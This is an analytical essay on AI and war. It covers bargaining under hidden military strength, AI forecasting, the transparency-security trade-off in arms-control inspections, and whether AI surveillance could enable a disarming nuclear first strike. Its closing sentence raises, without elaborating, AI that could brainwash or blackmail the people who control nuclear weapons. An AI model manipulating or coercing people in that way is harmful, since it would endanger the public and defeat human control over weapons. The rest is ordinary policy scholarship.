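If two states are hiding their strength from each other, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even with a binding treaty. A strong state will not settle without a large share. If it could get that share just by claiming to be strong, a weak state would make the same claim, so the claim has to carry some risk of war. Intelligence would therefore be very valuable even if it revealed only strength.

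### Forecasting who would win

An AI forecaster that both sides trusted could give them a common estimate of who would win. If A and B both believe that A would win with probability 0.6, they can find a division that both prefer to war, even if that estimate is wrong. But each side needs a reason to accept an estimate it dislikes, and the most obvious reason is the forecaster's record of accuracy.

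AI systems now have a good record on ordinary forecasting questions. The website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in the spring of 2026, and by 0.26 that summer. The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals outscored every individual AI system.

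AI systems that match the best human forecasters can still be far from perfect foresight. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains the scores on another test, ForecastBench, where perfect foresight earns 100 and always answering 50 percent earns 50. The best AI systems score 68.8, and people with outstanding records, called "superforecasters", score 68.9. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving each event on a list a 68.9 percent chance if all of them then happened. The comparison between people and AI is also indirect, because the people answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

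A more serious objection is that wars are one-off events with no test data. Forecasters earn trust through their record on many questions whose answers are soon known, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Nobody has seen a war between two powers with advanced AI, and the forecast that matters is conditional on one starting. If the forecast keeps the peace, nobody learns whether it was right. Alexander reports that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested them in about late 2025. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that the systems had improved but were still behind the best people.

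The institute is trying to make up for the missing data with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one thing. Militaries could test a forecaster on simulated wars in the same way. Those tests would show how well the forecaster reasons from the simulation's rules, but rivals often disagree about what the rules should be, for example, about whether A's new weapon works.

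In her chapter of the 2025 volume, Kreps proposes something close to a shared forecaster, an advanced AI that could model the economic damage from sanctions or the risk that a proxy war would spread, and so help leaders see how a rival might interpret their actions. She considers a single UN-run system unrealistic. Governments and companies would instead build their own simulators and agree on common assumptions, stress tests and output formats. She accepts that such systems could reinforce a shared mistake if governments treated their output as neutral truth.

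Common formats would not give the simulators the same evidence. A's simulator would include A's secret weapon and B's would not, so their forecasts would differ just as the governments' do. If A entered the weapon into a shared system, B would have to decide whether to believe the entry, which is the original problem of cheap talk, and A might also plant false evidence to support it. Shared forecasting seems most useful for disagreements that come from different reasoning about facts both sides already know, and it may help there even if the forecasts are unreliable. Harford cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes finding that participating in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. Officials from rival countries might benefit from working through forecasts together, but not if they left the work to a machine.

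### Secrets that lose their value

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast tanks, which still work after an enemy learns about them, with clandestine capabilities, which may not. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. A country gets no deterrence from such a capability while it stays hidden, but the country risks losing it by proving that it exists. A bare claim to have it will probably not be believed.

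Green and Long suggest that a government can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were real, while apparently feeding it false details of how they worked. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the rival can counter it.

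Many cyberattacks fail both tests because they depend on a particular flaw that the victim can repair once it knows where to look. If AI makes hacking much cheaper, a growing share of each side's strength may consist of attacks that it cannot demonstrate without making them useless. Each side would count its own secret attacks but not the other's when estimating who would win, which leads to mutual optimism.

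Secrecy can also mislead the government that practices it. Green and Long note that very few American officials know of all their country's secret programs, and that participants in classified war games must often trust that a hidden capability exists and will work. One player called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon may underperform or fail entirely if its users never get to practice with it in realistic conditions. Intelligence cannot reveal a rival's true strength if the rival has misjudged it too.

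### When ambiguity deters

A weak country may be safer if its enemies are unsure how weak it is. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections by a big power. Refusal partly substitutes for having the weapons, so the small power has less reason to acquire them. If the big power could always tell whether the small power had them, the small power would need real weapons to deter it.

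The protection is unreliable because the big power may attack over weapons that do not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Baliga and Sjöström also find that talk can help bring about inspections when the big power would learn the most from them. But the tough messages that make inspections more likely must also imply a greater risk that the small power is arming, since otherwise the small power would have no reason to be honest.

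Ambiguity may be even more attractive to a country with two enemies. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, considers a country with one neighbor inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to attack first if the country is becoming strong. Revealing either weakness or growing strength would provoke one of them, so the country may prefer to reveal nothing. Whether this works depends partly on how good the neighbors' intelligence is, and AI may improve that intelligence enough to remove the option.

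### Learning that a rival is ahead

Openness can also confirm a rival's worst fears. In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, A attacks because war now is worth 5 to it and peace at most 3.7. If no shift were coming, peace could be worth up to 7. Suppose A does not know whether B has the program that would cause the shift. If A thinks the program is as likely to exist as not, peace is worth up to about 5.35 on average, and A can be persuaded to wait. An inspection that found the program would then start a war. But if A is 80 percent sure that the program exists, peace is worth at most about 4.4, and A will attack without an inspection. In that case, an inspection could prevent the war if it found no program.

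How frightened governments already are therefore matters a great deal, and contributors to the 2025 volume disagree about where the fear will come from. Kreps compares the ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She favors a faster, more open race, with published test results and visible computing capacity but not full inspection. She admits that a country that opened up alone could put itself at a disadvantage, and suggests small, verifiable steps.

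Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of diplomacy and thinking about deterrence, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and escalate the conflict before people understand it. More openness about strength would do little to stop such a war.

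Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full artificial general intelligence 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Ambiguity is a larger problem than speed if the wait is long, but not if it is short, and past forecasts that proved too slow favor Brundage's timetable. The model of power shifts also counts against hurrying, because sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones. But Kreps's case for openness does not depend on her case for speed, and Brundage also wants countries to verify one another's safety and security standards.

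Mueller gives more weight to what leaders believe about the pace of AI development than to the pace itself. If Fearon is right that AI will not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, evidence of what a rival's systems can do might calm leaders who fear such a strike. News of a rival's lead might not alarm them either. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first, learn what it could through espionage, and rely on putting the technology to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company.

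## Why monitoring can endanger the side being monitored

A government may want to keep inspectors out of its military bases even if it has no banned weapons there, because what they see could help a rival attack. This transparency-security trade-off is likely to be worst where attacking is easy, since a rival that learns of a weak point is better able to exploit it.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals would engage in an arms race when they could agree on the balance it would produce and save the money. Fearon asked a similar question about war. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, yet governments seldom agree to limits. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

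Coe and Vaynman find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why states do not agree to limit their arms, is incomplete. A state cannot easily prove its resolve, but it can prove that it is not arming by letting the other side inspect whatever it likes. If cheating would be detected immediately, neither side would have to trust the other, so states must have another reason to refuse inspection.

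### Two requirements for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states, A and B, divide a stake each period, as in the earlier example of a shift in power. B can arm, and A can watch B and respond with a costly action such as an invasion, an air strike, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own.

In each period, A either takes this action, which ends the bargaining, or offers B a share of the stake. B then decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B rejects the offer, conflict follows. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. An investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once, and A has to offer better terms from then on. After a failure, B can try again.

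A may also detect an investment that has not yet succeeded. While B is closed, A has only unilateral monitoring, such as satellites, and detects the investment with probability τ<sub>c</sub>. If B opens up to cooperative monitoring, such as inspections, the probability rises to τ<sub>o</sub>. A can miss an investment but never detects one that B hasn't made. A may also learn from B's openness how to fight B more effectively, which improves A's expected outcome in a conflict and worsens B's.

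Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already assumes. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of what a state is hiding.

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A promises B better terms. Each promise leads to a requirement.

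The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating a losing choice for B. Let *S* be the value that the deal saves by sparing both sides the cost of arming or conflict. Let *G* be how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating, and let δ be the discount factor. If A detects a failed investment with probability τ, a deal can keep B from cheating only if

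δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from investing minus its cost. The left side is the most that B can lose by cheating. A can reward B with at most *S*, and can withdraw the reward only if it learns of the investment, either because the weapons appear or because monitoring reveals it beforehand.

If τ<sub>c</sub> is high enough to meet this condition, the two states can make a closed deal, which needs no inspectors. Otherwise B has to allow enough monitoring for τ<sub>o</sub> to meet it. The minimum rises if B could arm quickly or if the weapons would make a large difference. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody is supposed to have any.

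The security requirement is that A must also want to keep its word. Once B is open, A could use what it has learned to attack B or to win an arms race against it. B could expel the inspectors and then arm. This would bring an immediate response, but A would have to fight a B that was no longer exposed. What A could expect to get by exploiting its knowledge and what B could expect to get by expelling the inspectors must add up to no more than the total value of the stake. Otherwise no division satisfies both sides, so there is a limit to how open B can be.

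A deal is possible only if the minimum set by the transparency requirement is no higher than the maximum set by the security requirement. If it is higher, any inspection thorough enough to reassure A would also tempt A to attack B. Both sides would gain from a deal, but A cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees. In a version of the model where both states can arm and inspect each other, a deal is impossible if the trade-off is too severe for even one of them.

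### An illustration with numbers

A simpler example, not taken from Coe and Vaynman's model, shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose B gains 3 by cheating unseen and loses 2 if A catches it. If A detects cheating with probability *p*, B expects 3(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 3 − 5*p* from cheating. This is positive when *p* is below 0.6, so *p* must be at least 0.6 to deter B.

In a simple model, B's openness ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the probability of detection. A deal requires openness of at least 0.6. A gains 1 from keeping the deal, or *e* times the level of openness from exploiting what it learns. If *e* is 1.25, A keeps the deal as long as openness is no more than 0.8, so any level from 0.6 to 0.8 works. If *e* is 2, A keeps the deal only if openness is no more than 0.5, so no level works. The deal becomes impossible once *e* exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

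Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result is that when inspections reveal nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. In the example, *e* would be zero and there would be no upper limit on openness. If undetected cheating gained B 98 instead of 3, the probability of detection would have to reach 0.98, but B would have no reason to refuse that.

Coe and Vaynman reason that under perfect monitoring, cheating leads to the same outcome as having no deal. B arms just as fast, A sees it at once, and A responds just as slowly as it would without a deal. The deal does not reduce A's security, and it saves both sides the expense of arming. This changes how to interpret Debs and Monteiro's finding that arming leads to war only when it is hidden. B could choose to reveal its arming, so in Coe and Vaynman's account, hidden arming causes war only because A cannot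 promise not to misuse what B would show it.

The result depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that B can make only modest progress in one period, which gives A time to react. In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, the whole stake was worth 10 over time, A could get 5 by fighting at once, and B could get 7 after its rise. A will not accept a deal worth less than 5, so B can get at most 5 by keeping to a deal. If B could finish arming within a single period, it would have 7 from the next period on, and even perfect inspectors would report the cheating too late. B would therefore cheat unless arming was very expensive.

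### Battleships, missiles and palaces

Governments have agreed to arms limits without inspectors when the weapons were hard to hide. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and they held down naval competition until the mid-1930s. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that "it would not be long before the Admiralty heard" about a new one. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but these mattered little.

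Satellites later did the same for nuclear missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defenses on both sides, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American officials privately did not want them in their own factories either. By the time of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced an agreement in 1972, the United States was willing to rely on satellites. Satellites could count launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. Better satellites may not have been the only reason the talks succeeded. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union had also opposed the 1964 freeze because it was behind in numbers at the time.

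Between the world wars, a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked limits on armies and air forces, as they had already done in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. But they would also have discovered how short of war material Britain was. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The United States feared that inspections would show Japan the gaps in the American defense of the Philippines.

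Britain's concern fits the model only loosely. In the model, the danger is that the inspector will use what it learns to fight. British ministers were worried partly that an ally would lose confidence in them, because France was counting on a British promise to help defend it against Germany, and they feared inspections would show that promise to be worthless.

Coe and Vaynman also considered whether governments had limited warships because they saw them as offensive, an explanation that would fit Jervis's theory better. They found little sign of this in the conference transcripts and internal British and American papers. Negotiators did discuss the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, but each government argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

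Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is their example of a trade-off too severe for any deal. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it had chemical and biological weapons and had come very close to building a nuclear one. Afterward, it still had the people who could restart the work. American intelligence had missed much of this, and the outside world learned about most of the biological program only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family dispute. Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington.

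But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. To be sure that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to search the palaces where Saddam lived and get access to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programs and guarded him. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, participants discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence of guilt.

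Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. They reject the common view that Saddam stayed ambiguous to deter Iran, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it. Their conclusion assumes that the United States mainly wanted to end the weapons programs. If it wanted Saddam gone in any case, a clean report might not have saved him. Iraq also planned to resume the programs once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely.

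Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles were small and their launchers could move at night, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to realize that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

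In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed narrower checks. Inspectors would have access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the United States judged that the checks provided enough transparency. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to conceal waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

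In her book, Vaynman stresses the political uncertainty of the time. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. She thinks such doubts probably made the treaty possible. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival has strong reasons to cheat sees no point in a deal, while one that puts the chance nearer to 50 percent may take the risk, but only if it can monitor its rival closely. Her two explanations are compatible, since doubt gave both governments a reason to try for an agreement and narrower inspections made trying safer.

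The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but only some unknown part of that spending is due to the trade-off. The evidence is best on the American side. In 1951, for example, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but bring a greater risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". Soviet internal records are scarcer, and public negotiating positions are an unreliable guide because the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

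### When better sensors make agreement harder

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that when monitoring is the obstacle, whether better technology solves the problem depends on what the technology improves.

Sensors that work from outside a country's borders make agreements easier. A satellite collects the same pictures whether or not a treaty exists, so using them to check compliance creates no new danger. In the numerical example, suppose satellites alone gave A a 0.3 chance of detecting cheating, and B's openness added to this. B would then need an openness of only 0.3 to bring the total to 0.6, and a deal would be possible even if *e* were 2. Vaynman expects small, cheap satellites to make agreements more likely. Nearly 1,000 satellites weighing ten kilograms or less were operating by April 2021, and companies and universities owned about 80 percent of them.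 Commercial pictures also let a government prove a violation in public without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

Sensors that need the other side's permission have to meet another test, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control: the monitoring state must be able to limit what it collects and prove that it has done so. A fixed camera does well because both sides can agree on its resolution and the direction it faces. A human inspector does worse because the host can choose the route and confiscate any notes, but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or check what the inspector remembers. A drone flying over a rival's territory is worse still, because it could easily leave its route, and its owner would have to reveal how it works to prove that it will not.

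She thinks AI does badly on this test. An analyst with AI can combine a few harmless details from an inspection with millions of other records and find a weakness in the inspected state. That state used to have a fair idea of what it needed to hide, but now it cannot be sure which details are dangerous. The monitoring state cannot easily reassure it. Showing how the software works might reveal how advanced the monitoring state's military research is, and even its own engineers cannot fully explain what a neural network does.

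In the example, AI that raised *e* from 1.25 to 2 would end a deal that had been working, even if the inspectors saw the same things as before. AI also helps to find violations in satellite images and intercepted messages, which makes inspections less necessary. In 2021, Vaynman thought unexpected failures would limit this benefit. AI systems have since become far more capable, which strengthens both the case that they help with remote monitoring and the case that they make cooperation riskier.

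A state's ability to hide things can also make agreements more or less likely. A state that can better hide unrelated secrets has less to fear from inspectors. But if it can also better hide violations, its rival will demand closer inspection. Vaynman expects AI to help more with hiding violations, partly because it can produce convincing false images. Overall, she judges that AI makes agreements less likely.

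One remedy is for rivals to build the monitoring software together from the start, so that both know its limits. The United States and the Soviet Union developed monitoring technology together even when relations were tense. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state has complied, though a rival's spies can infiltrate such a body, as happened in Iraq. Engineers are also developing techniques that filter out secrets before the inspector sees the result. Without such safeguards, Vaynman thinks treaties may continue to rely on cameras and human inspectors, because everyone understands how much these methods can reveal.

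### AI in the dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied why some technologies are harder to control than others. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they looked for more specific differences among the major weapon technologies of the last 150 years and identified two properties that matter.

When a technology has low distinguishability, meaning its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, inspectors have to look more closely. They are also more likely to come across other secrets when the technology has high integration, meaning the armed forces and the economy use it widely. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, low distinguishability raises the minimum level of openness, and high integration lowers the maximum.

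| | Used for a few purposes | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology: needs close inspection, which reveals little else | Cyber weapons and drones: the "dead zone" |

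Policy choices can move a technology from one group to another. In the 1960s, American and Soviet nuclear missiles stood on launch pads much like those used for space rockets. By the 1970s, both countries had moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them from attack, which also made them easy to tell from space rockets. This, along with better satellites, probably helped SALT I.

In their chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. The same algorithms can manage a company's supply chain or coordinate a swarm of attack drones. To verify a limit on military AI, inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system, all of which could reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which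 inspects civilian nuclear facilities. States could admit nuclear inspectors because inspecting a power plant reveals little about a country's armed forces.

They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to control. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a cargo ship with an AI navigator and hidden missile launchers might look just like any other cargo ship.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognizable. Members could digitally watermark military systems, run them on special chips and separate networks, and require them to make decisions in ways that people can audit. The cartel would check compliance and sell military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. The precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and place tighter restrictions on countries outside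 the group.

Companies would join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and can insist on certified products. Companies also want to keep access to regulated markets. The US chemical industry, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also do some of the enforcement, as customs agencies do for the international diamond certification scheme.

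The paper leaves a weakness in the plan unresolved. A watermark identifies a military system only if its owner puts one in, and a government that wanted to cheat would leave it out. The cartel would then have to inspect supposedly civilian systems, which brings back the trade-off. The plan also would not distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones in the way Jervis hoped, since a system marked as military could still be built for attack.

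Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their proposed cartel depends on four conditions: nobody can keep a secret lead for long, cheating brings only a limited advantage, the rules do not expose sensitive company information, and the first country to reach artificial general intelligence does not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. They consider these conditions plausible because they expect the major powers to reach milestones at about the same time and companies to publicize their breakthroughs. If one country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the cartel would fail when its members most needed it.

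### Where AI does and does not fit

The case for a dead zone is strongest for limits on how armed forces use AI and weaker for limits on the equipment needed to develop it. Coe and Vaynman compare two ways to stop a country from building nuclear weapons, which are to limit its production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb) or to stop it from turning that material into a weapon. Producing the material is slow and requires a few large plants, which inspectors can watch without visiting military bases. Turning it into a weapon is a small, quick job that engineers can disguise as tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors might have to visit many bases to rule it out.

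Training the most advanced AI models is like producing fissile material, as long as it requires very large data centers. Adapting a finished model for war is more like assembling the bomb. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialized factories. They point out that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American restrictions on chip exports. This shows that it is hard to deny a rival the means to build AI, but not that it would be as hard to count the data centers of a rival that had agreed to a limit.

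A limit could also apply to civilian and military AI alike, so that inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the great powers between the world wars, who could have banned making any motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to see, but the economic cost might have been too high. A general limit on AI training would likewise sacrifice some civilian benefits. The original model does not cover deals of this kind.

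Inspecting a data center may still reveal a great deal. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be mildest where private companies with no role in national security own the sites and a free press already reports much of what inspectors would learn. American AI companies partly fit this description, but they also work for the government. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that it had deployed its model Claude in a top-secret environment to help the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons evaluate risks. China is a more closed society, so it has more to lose from the same inspection, and its refusal alone would prevent a mutual deal.

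AI fits the model least well on speed. Vaynman and Volpe think armed forces could convert civilian AI systems to military use in hours rather than months. Coe and Vaynman's optimistic result holds only if arming is gradual enough for the other side to respond. A limit on training might meet this condition if a violator needed months to build and run a new data center. A ban on military uses of models that already exist probably would not meet it, even if inspections revealed no secrets.

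The trade-off also makes transparency partly dependent on defense. An inspector's knowledge of a rival's networks or buildings is valuable only if it can help an attack succeed, so rivals with weak defenses, which need verification most, also risk the most by accepting it. In the numerical example, defenses that reduced *e* from 2 to 1.25 would make a deal possible without any improvement in monitoring. Better software security in data centers could have this effect for AI, since flaws that inspectors noticed would be less useful to hackers.

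## When better surveillance makes a nuclear first strike easier

The location of its weapons is the most dangerous information a nuclear power could reveal. Jervis judged that two countries with second-strike forces are about as safe as if defense had the advantage, but much of that safety depends on keeping the weapons hidden. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. The submarines and trucks are easy to destroy once an enemy has found them. A country that could locate all of a rival's weapons at once might hope to destroy them before the rival could fire any.

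Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, expects AI to strengthen deterrence if it gives governments a better idea of each other's capabilities and intentions. But knowing where each other's weapons are could weaken deterrence.

### Counting weapons and locating them

The same satellite can help a government verify an arms agreement and plan a nuclear first strike. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) notes that better pictures make it easier to count a rival's weapons and check that it is keeping an agreement, so governments have less reason to assume the worst. But frequent pictures could also show where missile trucks go after they leave their bases.

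A weapon count stays useful much longer than a weapon's location. A country needs years to build a submarine, so last month's total is probably still right, but a missile aimed at where a truck was parked last month will miss it. Inspectors can therefore count weapons at a shipyard, base or factory, and the country can hide them afterward. Under SALT I, the United States could count Soviet submarines by satellite without following them to sea. Under the INF Treaty, the sensor at the factory checked what type of missile was leaving, but not where it went next.

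Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, credits New START, a US-Russian treaty signed in 2010, with reassuring each country that the other had no secret advantage. He worries that tracking missile trucks would make such treaties harder to verify, because the country being tracked might build decoys. Decoys would make a first strike harder, but also make the real weapons harder to count.

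Even counting weapons carries some risk. An attacker that knows the exact total can work out how many weapons it still has to find, and a low limit leaves it fewer to destroy. Up-to-date information about readiness can also be dangerous. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a country that sees its rival preparing to disperse its forces may be tempted to attack before they leave their bases.

### What a disarming strike would take

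A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017, according to the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They argued that greater accuracy had made silos vulnerable and that better sensors were starting to make mobile weapons vulnerable too. Hiding had failed before, when the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during the Cold War.

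Pimpale (2026) extends the argument to AI in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. A country far ahead in AI could then afford vast networks of satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors, and its rivals could not afford enough extra weapons to keep up.

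Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. Research and administration account for 50 to 70 percent of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, though he points out that production also includes a good deal of engineering work and that some satellite parts cost far more than their materials.

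Even with cheap hardware, an attacker would have to find every weapon, track each one until the attack, destroy them all at nearly the same time, and be confident beforehand that the plan would work.

Satellite cameras need daylight and clear skies to see targets on land, and they have both about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that satellites could have seen all four at once less than 1 percent of the time. Radar works at night and through clouds. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that each additional large military radar satellite would cost about $1 billion, whereas the Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million. But a small satellite surveys only about a hundredth as much ground, so covering the same area with small satellites would still cost $500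 million to $1 billion. Fetter and Sankaran still think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the ground almost continuously.

Software would then have to recognize the launchers. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, noted that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training AI systems, and that AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search. But launchers can be disguised. In the 1980s, Soviet designers worked on a mobile missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary freight truck, when hundreds of thousands of freight trucks were on Soviet roads.

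Submarines are harder to find. Pimpale suggests that radar satellites could detect their wakes and that lasers could detect submarines up to 200 meters down in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran are much less optimistic about radar. They say it might detect the wake of a shallow, fast submarine, but only if the searcher already knew where to look. They also say that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters leaves no detectable wake.

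Pimpale accepts that satellites would catch only glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution points to "basic problems of physics" that limit the range, speed and communications of such drones (O'Connor, 2026, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*). Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) finds that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent. Britain's most senior naval officer said in August 2026 that the country and its allies were struggling to contain Russian submarines (Allison, 2026, *First Sea Lord admits allies struggling with Russian subs*).

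Finding a mobile missile once is not enough to destroy it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that the truck carrying it keeps moving while the attacker sends the truck's position to its own forces and waits for their missile to arrive. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that fairly simple countermeasures might defeat a planned American radar system, but that China could not be sure its missiles would survive an attack by the huge US arsenal. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that researchers have vastly underestimated how hard tracking is because they assume that countries will operate their launchers badly.

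The attack also has to destroy every target. Suppose a rival has 50 hidden submarines and trucks, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 50 is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.9 percent for each. One surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. The rival might also launch its missiles before the attack arrived. Land-based missiles take roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, though Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine 2,000 kilometers away could arrive in ten minutes.

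### Why more data may not be enough

Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explains that a country once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. With nuclear weapons it can skip that step, so even a weak country can make invasion too dangerous. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. An AI-driven economic boom would not change this unless it also removed the rival's ability to retaliate.

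The defender can make its movements impossible to predict. If a commander privately flips a coin to decide which road a launcher takes, even a superintelligent system cannot predict the choice, because it has no information about the flip. A satellite can still detect the launcher once it is on the road, so the launcher still needs cover or decoys.

Fearon does not see how even advanced AI could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse it. In the example above, an attacker could not know whether its success rate for each target was 99.9 percent or 95 percent. At 95 percent, its chance of destroying all 50 would be only about 8 percent.

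A country that still felt threatened could hide weapons on the seabed or inside its rival's territory, or keep its missile submarines in a large lake such as Baikal, where enemy ships could not hunt them. Fearon admits he has no answer to AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons.

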